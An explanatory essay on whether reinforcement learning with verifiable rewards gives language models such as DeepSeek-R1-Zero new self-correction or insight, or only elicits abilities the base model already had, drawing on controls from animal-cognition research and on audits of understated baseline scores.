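# Ruling out simpler explanations before crediting reinforcement learning with new cognitive behaviors

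## What is claimed for reinforcement learning, and what else could explain it

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and changes so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. Since early 2025, developers have used it widely to turn language models into "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer and score much higher on mathematics and programming. The working often contains passages that resemble a person having second thoughts. Many readers have taken these passages as signs that training gave the model a new capacity to correct itself, to deliberate, or even to have an insight. Others suspect that the model already had the capacity, or that the passages mean less than they seem to. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still described the question as under debate.

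The starting point is a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given some text, it assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. This process, called sampling, involves chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A base model sometimes doesn't answer an exam question at all and instead continues with another question, as web pages often do.

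### One question through a training step

The training at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model samples answers and an automatic check determines which ones earn a reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples: comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, running a program against tests, and passing a step of a theorem to a proof checker. This training doesn't require people to write worked examples, and nobody grades the model's own working.

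*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an illustration. If 834 students at a school take music, and they make up two thirds of the school, how many students are there? The answer is 1,251. Suppose a model answers sixteen times. Four responses reach 1,251, nine multiply by two thirds instead of dividing and get 556, and three ramble without reaching a number. A short program compares each final answer with 1,251 and gives the four correct responses a reward of 1 and the other twelve a reward of 0.

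GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, then scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. It subtracts the average reward, here 0.25, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. This gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of the correct answers become slightly more likely in their contexts and the tokens of the wrong answers slightly less likely. The next time the model is trained on this question, perhaps five of the sixteen answers will be right.

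This is the only training signal. If all sixteen answers are wrong, none scores above the rest, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model must therefore already answer correctly some of the time. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's work for *Nature*, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the right answer is among the model's fifteen or so most likely guesses, training can move it to the top. The reward also applies to the whole response, so if a correct answer contains a detour, a pointless check or the word "wait", those tokens become more likely along with the step that led to the answer.

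Researchers usually report results as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, or as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. The two can be far apart. A model with a one-in-four chance of answering the music question correctly on each try has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%.

### What DeepSeek reported

The claim that reinforcement learning produces new cognitive behaviors spread mostly because of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek described it in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised account that September. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they applied RLVR directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples to imitate. Training ran for thousands of steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers apiece. The team prompted the model to put its reasoning and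 its answer in separate pairs of tags, and rewarded it for following that format and for answering correctly. They deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to try a particular strategy, so that whatever behaviors appeared would come from the model and the reward. This sensible precaution is part of why the result impressed people.

Pass@1 accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January version of the paper and to 77.9% in the revised version. Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The revised paper adds a count of ten "reflective" words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" hardly occurred early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after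 step 8,000.

These are all measurements, but raw word counts cannot distinguish more reflection from more text, because a response that is several times longer will contain more of nearly every word, including "but" and "check". The surge in "wait" also roughly coincided with an increase in the length limit. At about step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point.

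The "aha moment" is a different sort of evidence: a single passage from an intermediate version of the model, which was working on an equation with nested square roots. The response squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and arrives at a fourth-degree equation. Then it breaks off with a string of "wait"s, announces an aha moment, returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The printed excerpt stops before any answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the second attempt got further than the first. It also comes without a success rate for such passages. In January the team nonetheless presented the passage as a sign that a model with the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

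The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* is more careful. The team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised paper's conclusion says that reflection and self-verification "appeared to emerge organically", and also that training unlocks substantial potential in the base model. Unlocking potential is much closer to elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has, than to teaching it a new one.

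### Defining the behaviors so that a test could fail to find them

Self-correction is a model revising its own wrong reasoning without outside feedback. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, call this intrinsic self-correction and distinguish it from the extrinsic kind, in which a checking program, a tool or a further prompt triggers the revision. Evidence of intrinsic self-correction must include a wrong step or provisional answer, a right one later in the same response, and no help in between. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, sorted one base model's self-reflections into four patterns: confirming a right answer, repairing a wrong one, spoiling a right one, and going round in circles without reaching a valid answer. Only the repairs are self-correction, though any of the four may contain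 a phrase like "let me check that again". Self-correction also requires more than noticing a problem. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven models on picture-and-word puzzles and found that models detected conflicts in their reasoning without then revising it effectively.

Longer deliberation means extra text that helps the model reach the right answer. Length is often used as a measure of deliberation, perhaps because it is easy to count, but a model can easily write more without deliberating more. Wang and colleagues could make a base model write far more than usual and score worse by fixing the first few tokens of its response. A test of deliberation has to measure how accuracy changes when the extra text is removed, or when other responses get the same number of tokens.

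Insight is the most demanding of the three. Here it means an abrupt change of approach that solves a problem the model had failed before. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro turn this into a definition with thresholds. They take a single problem and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and they call a point where a response drops one approach and takes up another a reasoning shift. A checkpoint has an "aha" moment on the problem if it meets three conditions:

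1. At every earlier checkpoint, the chance of a correct answer was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the chance that a response contained a shift was below δ₂.
3. At the present checkpoint, responses with a shift are correct more often than responses in general, by more than δ₃. In symbols, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ₃.

The first condition excludes problems the model could already solve, the second excludes models that were already prone to shifts in reasoning, and the third excludes shifts that achieve nothing. No single response can meet this definition, because every condition concerns rates over many samples. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because responses that contain a shift may differ from the rest in other ways, so a higher success rate among them does not prove that the shift was responsible.

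### The rival explanations

A rival explanation accounts for the behavior without supposing that training created a new ability. Six come up again and again.

1. The behavior was already there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, make this case about DeepSeek-V3-Base itself, the model from which R1-Zero came.
2. It only became more frequent. The trained model that Zhang and colleagues examined writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and its base model about 0.3 times, which is seldom but not never.
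3. The training formula favors length. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO as DeepSeek used it goes easier on a wrong answer the longer it is, an objective bias that would stretch responses whether or not the added text helped.
4. The prompt hid the ability at the start. If the prompt template (the fixed text around the question) does not suit the base model, the first score is too low, and part of the later gain is the model getting used to the template.
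5. The model had seen the test problems. Such contamination lets a model recall an answer that it appears to work out.
6. The observer read too much into the words. Training can raise the probability of "wait" as it can of any other token, and the human meaning of the word is no evidence about the computation behind it.

These explanations are compatible with one another, and none of them covers everything. A formula that favors length could explain longer responses, but not a fivefold rise in the AIME score. Contamination could explain part of that rise, though not the use of "wait". To limit contamination, the DeepSeek team removed texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, including about six million in mathematics alone. *DeepSeek-R1* concedes that paraphrased problems could have slipped through and that tests published before 2024 may be affected. But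 R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which postdates the base model's training data, so memorized problems are unlikely to be the main explanation.

DeepSeek's description of its data gives some support to the first explanation. The team says that it did not deliberately add synthetic text to the base model's training data. It also says that the data contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model's training data would therefore have included examples of writing that reconsiders an earlier step.

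### Two questions that often run together

Whether a trained model has an ability and whether reinforcement learning caused it are separate questions. To answer the first, researchers can give the model fresh problems and measure how often it corrects its own wrong reasoning without help. Testing the trained model alone cannot show what caused the ability, because, as Wang and colleagues note, seeing a behavior after training does not establish that the ability was missing before. That requires a comparison with the same model before training, and preferably with runs that differ in just one ingredient.

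Whether a model can correct itself and whether reinforcement learning taught it to are separate questions. A model might correct itself well because of text it was trained on years earlier. Reinforcement learning might also cause a sevenfold rise in reflective words without any self-correction behind them. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who also reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that the evidence is now "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone can bring very high performance. He is probably right, and R1-Zero's AIME score is good evidence for this. But high performance doesn't establish whether the model improved by acquiring self-correction, by using its existing abilities more reliably, or by some route that has little to do with the second thoughts in its output.

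Even the word "caused" is ambiguous here. If a model solved the music question in four of sixteen tries before training and in fifteen of sixteen after, training caused an improvement that any user would notice. It is harder to say whether training created an ability, because the base model could already find the answer, though not reliably.

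## How animal researchers test claims of insight

Animal psychologists have dealt with claims of insight for more than a century. Their subjects can't explain themselves, and a behavior that looks like reasoning may have a simpler cause. Arguing about how clever an animal looked settled little, so researchers learned to change one feature of the situation at a time and see which explanation still fit the results. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, urge AI researchers to borrow these methods, because a badly chosen test can lead them to credit a system with an ability it lacks or miss one it has.

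### The horse who seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Hans appeared to add, read, spell, recognize musical notes and know the calendar. He answered mostly by tapping a forefoot. His owner, Mr. von Osten, had taught him patiently and believed his abilities were real. Professor Stumpf had already investigated the case and found no deliberate trickery.

Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, reasoned that a horse that could really think should answer correctly even when nobody present knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them, and Hans answered 98% correctly when the questioner knew the number but only 8% when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the same sums after learning the answers, he got 29 right.

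Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the number with trials in which nobody did, so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or a bad mood. In one run, with the horse's owner, von Osten, as questioner, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 that no person had seen, then tapped 8 times once von Osten knew the number.

Hans evidently needed a human who knew the answer, but it was still unclear how that person helped. Pfungst found that Hans did just as well when nobody asked him the question, so the person had to be helping while he tapped. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he couldn't see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference.

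In an earlier test with smaller blinders, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peeked in 39 of 108 trials, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted those trials as ones in which the horse had seen nothing, which made it look as if Hans didn't need his eyes.

Pfungst watched von Osten closely and eventually found that Hans was skilled at reading a signal from his questioners. Without realizing it, they leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then tested this explanation by controlling the movement himself. When he suppressed it, Hans failed, and when he made it on purpose, he could get Hans to tap any number he liked.

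### What Köhler's chimpanzees had done before

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported a more difficult case in 1917, which Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) retell in *'Insight' in the pigeon*. He hung a banana out of reach in a room with six chimpanzees and left a wooden crate a few meters away. All six jumped for the banana and failed. One paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate close to the spot below the banana, sprang from it and tore the fruit down. No human was giving the chimpanzee signals. Köhler contrasted such solutions with those of Edward Thorndike's cats, which escaped from puzzle boxes by trial and error and got faster only gradually.

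Köhler's criterion for insight, quoted in *The irreconcilability of insight* (Shupe, 2024), was "the appearance of a complete solution" that took account of the whole situation. In 1956, W. H. Thorpe defined insight as "the sudden production of a new adaptive response" that the animal did not reach through trial behavior, and animal researchers still use this definition widely. An observer can see whether a response is sudden, but has to know the animal's past to tell whether the response is new and whether earlier trials led to it. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, point out that nobody knew much about what Köhler's chimpanzees had previously done with boxes. The "aha moment" in the DeepSeek transcript has the same weakness, because the transcript doesn't show what the base model had already learned.

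Shupe argues that researchers use "insight" for two different phenomena. Those who study people usually identify it by asking whether the solution came with an "aha" feeling. Animals can't answer, so those who study them use the word for problem-solving that ordinary learning by association doesn't explain. If Shupe is right, the animal experiments can help determine where a model's behavior came from, but they have no bearing on whether the model felt anything.

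### Pigeons with a known past

Epstein and colleagues dealt with the problem of animals' unknown past experience by controlling what their animals learned. Pigeons don't normally push objects toward targets or climb on objects to reach things, so the team could decide which birds would learn each behavior. They used eleven pigeons, a small cardboard box and a toy banana. The full training had three parts.

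1. *Pushing toward a target.* The bird learned to push the box toward a green spot, which the team moved around the base of the wall. The banana was never there. The team also withheld rewards for pushing when the spot was absent, until the bird stopped doing it.
2. *Climbing and pecking.* The team fixed the box in place under the banana, and the bird learned to climb onto it and peck the banana.
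3. *Giving up on direct attempts.* The bird spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it no longer flew or jumped at it.

For the test, the team hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. No bird had ever been rewarded for pushing the box toward the banana. The first three fully trained birds behaved almost identically. Each one stretched toward the banana, turned around, and looked back and forth between the banana and the box. Then, rather suddenly, it began to push the box toward the banana, correcting its course as it went. It stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Cook and Fowler report that each of these birds took under two minutes. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but it worked under harsh film lighting for the first 20 and solved the problem within four minutes of the team dimming the lights.

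The other seven birds went without some part of the training.

| Missing from the training | Birds | Behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 2 | Stretched toward the banana, which hung right above the box, and gave up. One stumbled onto the box and fell off. |
| Any pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box. |
| Pushing toward a target (these birds had learned only to push aimlessly) | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor. One happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes, then climbed and pecked. |
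| Giving up on jumping and flying | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about seven. |

The fully trained birds met Köhler's criteria for insight. Their solutions were sudden, direct and continuous, and the sequence as a whole was new to them. But whether a bird produced this apparently insightful solution depended on which parts of it the bird had already learned. The groups were very small, but they differed so clearly that a larger sample would probably not have changed the conclusion.

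According to Epstein and colleagues, the bird joined the parts through a process they call automatic chaining. By pushing the box under the banana, it created the scene in which it had learned to climb and peck. They are less sure why the birds pushed the box toward the banana. Birds that had learned to push toward the spot but not to peck the banana did not push the box toward the banana. They did so once they had learned to peck it. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a later experiment in which one bird combined four trained skills, including opening a door to get at the box.

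The birds may still have understood what they were doing, just as a person who already knows how to push and climb may combine the two because he sees the point. Cook and Fowler therefore designed a test in which understanding and chaining would lead to different behavior. They trained pigeons to push two boxes, one with a flat top and one that was useless for standing on because it had a funnel and blunt spikes on top. A bird that understood what the box was for should move only the flat one to the banana. One pigeon, which had previously solved the ordinary problem in 166 seconds, pushed both boxes about equally in two tests and never reached the banana. Another reached it every time but also pushed the useless box, in one test much farther than the flat one. With only the flat box available, this bird needed just 24 seconds to reach the banana. Later training confirmed that it could easily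 tell the two boxes apart.

Cook and Fowler also discovered by accident how much small details of training matter. Their first bird failed its first test because it kept pushing the box even when the box was near the banana. They reread the 1984 paper and realized they had left out the step of withholding rewards when the spot was absent. After six sessions with that step added, and with a short delay before each reward, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds. Someone who watched only the second test would have no reason to suspect that the solution depended on this extra training.

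### The same design on a touchscreen

Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, moved the design onto a touchscreen, where they could count every step. Pigeons pecked at small markers to steer a Pacman figure. They learned to take it around barriers to a banana and, in a separate arena, through a pair of portals to a green dot. Only three of the eight birds that started the training reached the next stage, five new puzzles that combined barriers, portals and the banana.

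In the first three puzzles, a wall blocked every route to the banana except through a portal. All three birds used the portals on their first attempt at each puzzle, although they had never used one to reach a banana. On the first puzzle, they averaged 4.7 steps more than the minimum of four. The team compared the birds with a program that moved the figure at random, which needed far more steps. This comparison helps show whether the birds were steering at all, but they could beat random movement without insight.

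The fourth puzzle is more informative because the portals were useless and the bird only had to go around a barrier. One bird went through the portals eleven times over about four and a half minutes before it headed for the banana. The other two avoided the portals on their first try but went through them repeatedly on their second. The portals had apparently become attractive in themselves because using them had often led to food.

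Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the birds showed insight, in the sense that they quickly produced an ordered solution to a new problem. They also report no evidence of mental simulation, so their claim is about the pattern of behavior and leaves its cause open. Their study included no birds without portal training, and only three of the eight birds remained, so it is hard to know how typical the performance was. The 1984 experiment is still the stronger demonstration that a sudden solution depends on earlier learning.

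### Crows that could not see the meat move

In another classic problem, meat hangs from a perch on a string, and to get it a bird must pull up a length of string, step on it to hold it, and pull again. Some birds solve this within seconds, and many researchers have credited them with working out the whole sequence in their heads. In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) propose a simpler mechanism. Each pull brings the meat closer, and seeing this acts as a small reward that makes the bird repeat what it just did. The bird would need to see the meat continuously, but it wouldn't need a plan.

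To distinguish the two accounts, the team hung the string through a three-centimeter-wide hole in a sheet of plywood. A crow could then see the meat only from directly above, where it is hard to judge whether something is getting closer. A crow that had already imagined the solution should manage without a good view, while one that relied on watching the meat should struggle.

The team tested twelve wild-caught New Caledonian crows in three groups of four. The experienced group practiced on the ordinary string before trying the one through the hole. The naive group started with the string through the hole. The third group did too, but with a mirror beside the hole that showed the meat from the side.

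On the ordinary string, three of the four experienced crows got the meat on their first trial. After they first succeeded in combining a pull with a step on the string, they followed 96.5% of their pulls with a step. At the hole, this fell to 55.7%, and they made ten times as many errors. They erred in 63% of attempts when they hadn't looked down the hole first, compared with 9% when they had. In the naive group, one crow solved the problem, improving gradually in a way that looked like trial and error. Another pulled the string 188 times without stepping on it. In the mirror group, two crows solved the problem about as efficiently as the experienced birds.

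The experienced birds' results favor the feedback account, because the birds got much worse even though their knowledge of the task had not changed. The statistical evidence is modest. The one-tailed test gave p = 0.0625 for the main comparisons, which is the lowest value it can give with four birds. The prediction can also be disputed, because people who know how to tie a knot may still fumble it in the dark.

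The mirror condition was meant to address this doubt, since it kept the awkward apparatus and restored only the view. But two successes out of four is almost no different from one out of four, and Taylor and colleagues themselves call for a larger sample. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) describes a later experiment that provides some further support. In it, researchers looped the strings so that the first few pulls didn't move the food at all, and the crows' performance again dropped sharply.

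Neilands and colleagues instead looked for errors that would reveal a lack of understanding. Their crows could release food by dropping a heavy block down a tube onto a platform, but light blocks didn't release it. A crow that understood force should choose heavy blocks. Only two of twelve crows dropped any blocks without further training, and the one that continued dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones. Crows that were later trained to drop objects picked the heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials, so the birds could tell the blocks apart. The crow that solved the task spontaneously apparently did so without any idea of weight.

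### Rewards that do not depend on the animal

In all these experiments, food might affect an animal in ways unrelated to what it learns, such as by making it livelier. To find out what the link between events contributes, a researcher needs a comparison animal that experiences the same events without the link.

A fair control is hard to arrange. Suppose a rat hears a tone before each electric shock and comes to fear the tone. A rat that gets only tones or only shocks is a poor comparison because it has had a different amount of stimulation. A popular alternative was to give the second rat both tones and shocks but never close together. Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, objected that this rat also learns something, namely that the tone means safety for a while.

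He proposed the truly random control, in which tones and shocks come on independent random schedules. The tone then carries no information about the shock:

P(shock | tone) = P(shock | no tone)

Some shocks will still follow a tone by chance. The following year, Rescorla's *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* reported that rats showed no fear of the tone when shocks were equally likely with and without it. Fear increased with the probability of shock during the tone and decreased with the probability of shock in its absence.

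Critics replied that the chance pairings could themselves cause learning. Kremer (1968), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and the Random Control Procedure*, reported pilot work in which animals under the random procedure suppressed their normal behavior. Rescorla had anticipated such results. He argued that whatever the random procedure produces is the baseline, and that the effect of the link is the difference from it. That is a reasonable way to define an effect, but it means that the procedure can affect the comparison group too.

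Rescorla's control applies to signals. The standard comparison for actions that earn rewards, which are closer to reinforcement learning, is the yoked control. One animal earns food by pressing a lever, and its partner in another cage gets the same food at the same times, whatever it does. If only the first animal presses more, the difference seems to arise because its food depends on pressing.

Yoking can itself affect behavior. A partner that happens to be grooming when food arrives may then groom more. Differences in excitability can also bias the comparison, even if food teaches the animals nothing. Suppose food only excites them, so that activity equals excitability times food. Half the animals have an excitability of 1 and half have 3, and each animal that can earn food gets an amount equal to its excitability. The earners' activity levels are then 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, for an average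 of 5. Their partners receive the same food, but their excitability is unrelated to it, so they average 2 × 2 = 4. The earners appear to have learned something, although no animal has. Researchers have since trained language models on random rewards as a comparison, and that training also has effects of its own.

### Can an animal tell when it doesn't know?

Self-correction requires some way of detecting that an answer may be wrong. Animal researchers study this with opt-out tests, which let the animal decline a question. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* sets four requirements: the researcher must be able to score a main task, the animal's performance on it must vary, the animal must have a second response such as declining, and the researcher must check that this response is associated with poor performance on the main task.

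The first such study in a nonhuman animal used a dolphin. The dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. Tones just below 2,100 hertz were hard to distinguish from the 2,100 hertz tone. A third paddle let the dolphin swap the current trial for an easy one. The dolphin pressed it mostly when the tone was near 2,100 hertz, so it seemed to know when it was unsure.

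Hampton accepts that the dolphin met all four requirements. He then lists three ways in which an animal could do so without looking inward.

- *Cues in the environment.* The dolphin may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom lead to food and avoided them, as it might avoid anything else that pays badly. To exclude this, the researcher switches to new stimuli and sees whether sensible declining carries over at once.
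- *Cues from its own behavior.* An animal that doesn't know the answer often dithers, and it could learn to decline whenever it has dithered. The remedy is to make it choose before it sees the test.
- *Competition between responses.* An animal that knows the answer responds quickly, which leaves no time to decline. When no answer comes readily, the decline paddle wins by default. The researcher can prevent this by offering the choice before or after the test and never alongside it.

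Hampton considers introspection, meaning that the animal has access to its own mental state, only when these accounts fail. He bases this on a distinction between private and public information. To tell whether you remember the title of a particular book, you have to search your memory, and nobody else can do it for you. But a friend could predict as well as you could whether you'd be able to answer a six-year-old's question about your profession. An animal's choice to decline is evidence of introspection only if it depends on information that an outside observer couldn't use.

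Researchers still disagreed about how much of the evidence for animal metacognition rules out simpler explanations. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, argued that low-level mechanisms can explain the data from existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, replied that associative learning explains some important results poorly. Hampton (2019) noted that rhesus monkeys monitor themselves in situations where capuchin monkeys seldom do. Because capuchins are also good at learning associations, this difference counts slightly against the associative view, but the two species differ in too many other ways for it to settle the question. Some researchers would favor the simpler account when the evidence is inconclusive, following Morgan's Canon, though others dispute that rule.

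### Counterparts for a language model

Each of these designs has at least a rough counterpart for a language model.

| Design with animals | Counterpart with a language model |
|---|---|
| Questioner doesn't know the answer (Pfungst) | Use new problems whose answers can't have leaked into the training data or the prompt |
| Withhold one part of the training (Epstein and colleagues) | Vary what the model learns before reinforcement learning, then give every version the same rewards |
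| Interfere with feedback during the task (Taylor and colleagues) | Change or remove words in a half-finished response and let the model continue |
| Compare with random movement (Rodrigues and colleagues) | Compare with many samples from the base model |
| Random schedule (Rescorla) | Reward answers at random |
| Yoked partner | Give one copy of the model the rewards that another copy earned |
| Opt-out test (Hampton) | Let the model decline before it answers, and check whether another model could predict its failures from the question alone |

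Testing a model differs from testing an animal in several ways, most of which help the researcher. A pigeon can meet the box-and-banana problem for the first time only once. A model's weights don't change when it answers a question, so a researcher can give the same checkpoint the same problem a thousand times and measure a rate, where Köhler had a single episode. A researcher can also copy a base model and train the copies under different rewards from an identical start. This removes the differences between partners that distort a yoked comparison, although sampling still involves chance and each condition needs several runs. If a behavior appears late in training, the researcher can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again with one thing changed, which is impossible with a chimpanzee.

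Models are harder to test than animals in one respect, because a base model's training text contains many descriptions of people puzzling over problems. Epstein's pigeons had never come across such a description, so they weren't imitating one when they looked back and forth between box and banana. A developer who kept the training text can search it for these descriptions. Outside researchers often have the model without the text, so, much like Köhler, they can't check what their subject encountered earlier unless they train a model of their own.

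## Measuring the model before training

A researcher without access to a base model's training text can still test the base model by giving it the same questions as the trained model and counting how often the behavior appears in each set of responses. If the base model already corrects itself, reinforcement learning didn't introduce self-correction.

The comparison is fair only if everything except the weights stays the same. Both models need the same questions, prompt, scoring program, sampling settings and rule for what counts as reflection. The sampling settings include temperature, which controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token, and the token limit, which matters because a response that is cut off may never reach an answer. Many published comparisons are looser than the standard ones by Zhang and colleagues, which used one prompt, a temperature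 of 0.6 and a limit of 8,192 tokens for both the base and trained models.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues ran the pre-test on six base models, using 500 questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Five were small models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The sixth was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which earlier critics of the "aha moment" had not tested. The team sampled eight responses to each question at each of ten temperatures.

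The team searched the responses for fifteen phrases, such as "recheck", "think again" and "go over the steps". They left out "wait" because it often appeared without any reflection. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether each response reflected on its own work. Both methods made mistakes. The phrase search flagged a response that used "check again" as an ordinary instruction in a search procedure, after increasing a number. GPT-4o-mini labeled a response as reflective when the response only moved from 496 to 492 while looking for a multiple of 3. The team therefore used each method to filter out the other's errors.

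Nearly all the base models showed self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero. While answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. Another of its responses contains an "Aha!", so the most famous sign of R1-Zero's supposed new ability was present before reinforcement learning.

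This result is weak evidence of how common reflection was, because a question counted if at least one of its eight responses reflected. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a base model reflected spontaneously in only about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 MATH problems. At that rate, the chance that at least one of eight responses reflects is 1 − 0.994⁸, or 4.7%. About 23 of the 500 questions would count, even though more than 99% of responses contained no reflection.

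Showing that a model lacks a behavior is also hard. In their February pilot study, Liu, Chen and colleagues found reflective phrases in every model family they tried except Llama 3. A month later, with a different list of phrases, they found that Llama-3.1-8B often wrote "think again".

The pilot study also introduced the idea of superficial self-reflection, meaning reflection that doesn't lead to a better solution. In one example, the model correctly found x = 12, then reconsidered and changed its answer to x = 4. Liu and colleagues then counted reflective phrases in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses and found that, across the range of temperatures, most occurred in responses with wrong answers.

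That count is weaker evidence than it sounds. The March paper reports that this model got only 33% of MATH-500 right with the same prompt template. If about two thirds of its responses are wrong, most of its reflective phrases will appear in wrong responses even when reflection makes no difference. The individual cases show that a base model's reflection can be useless or harmful, but they don't show how often this happens.

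### One trained model, three different gains

A prompt template can hide most of what a base model can do. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with three prompts. The R1 template is the tagged format DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer, and the third prompt is just the question.

The team also trained this model with reinforcement learning, using the Qwen template. The resulting model, Oat-Zero-7B, averaged 51.4% on the same benchmarks. The apparent gain from training depends heavily on which prompt the untrained model got.

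| Prompt for the untrained model | Untrained average | Trained average | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0% | 51.4% | 51.4 points |
| Qwen template | 26.5% | 51.4% | 24.9 points |
| Question only | 38.2% | 51.4% | 13.2 points |

(The paper prints one of the five question-only scores, for AIME 2024, as 0.2%. This is evidently a slip for 20%, because the average works out only with that figure.)

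Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained the base model on questions and answers joined as continuous text, in which case a question without a template would be the prompt closest to its training data. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, was the least likely of the six models to answer a question without a template, so no single prompt is neutral for every model.

Using the same prompt before and after training therefore isn't enough. A team could train and test with the R1 template throughout and still report a large gain that came mostly from the model getting used to the template. The pre-test should score the model with the training prompt, to show how much training helped someone who uses that prompt, and with the best simple prompt, to show how much improvement remains for training to explain.

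The table reuses one trained model, but the team also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately with each prompt, using a version of GRPO they had corrected for a length bias. Before training, the model averaged 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen template and 33.1% with the question alone. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached around 40%. Training therefore added about 32 points with the R1 template and about 7 with the question alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroys the model's ability and training then rebuilds it.

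With the Qwen template, training on grade-school word problems gave the best final score and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on the much harder benchmarks. Grade-school problems can hardly have taught it competition mathematics, so the model probably already had most of the necessary knowledge.

### Audits of published starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked whether seven popular papers on reinforcement learning gave scores for the untrained model that were too low. They compared each score with the developer's official score or with a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers gave scores that were significantly too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. They suspected that the low scores came from unsuitable prompts,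 programs that failed to find the answer in the response, poor temperature settings and short token limits.

One of the seven papers reported that ordinary training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 28.8 points, from about 49%. In the standardized evaluation, the untrained model scored 64.3%, and the gain from that baseline would be only about 14 points. The prompt could easily explain a discrepancy of this size, since in tests by Liu and colleagues the same model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the Qwen template and 69.0% with the question alone.

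Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't retest the trained models, so a better evaluation might have raised those models' scores too. Their audit gives good reason to doubt the size of the reported gains, but it can't determine the true size.

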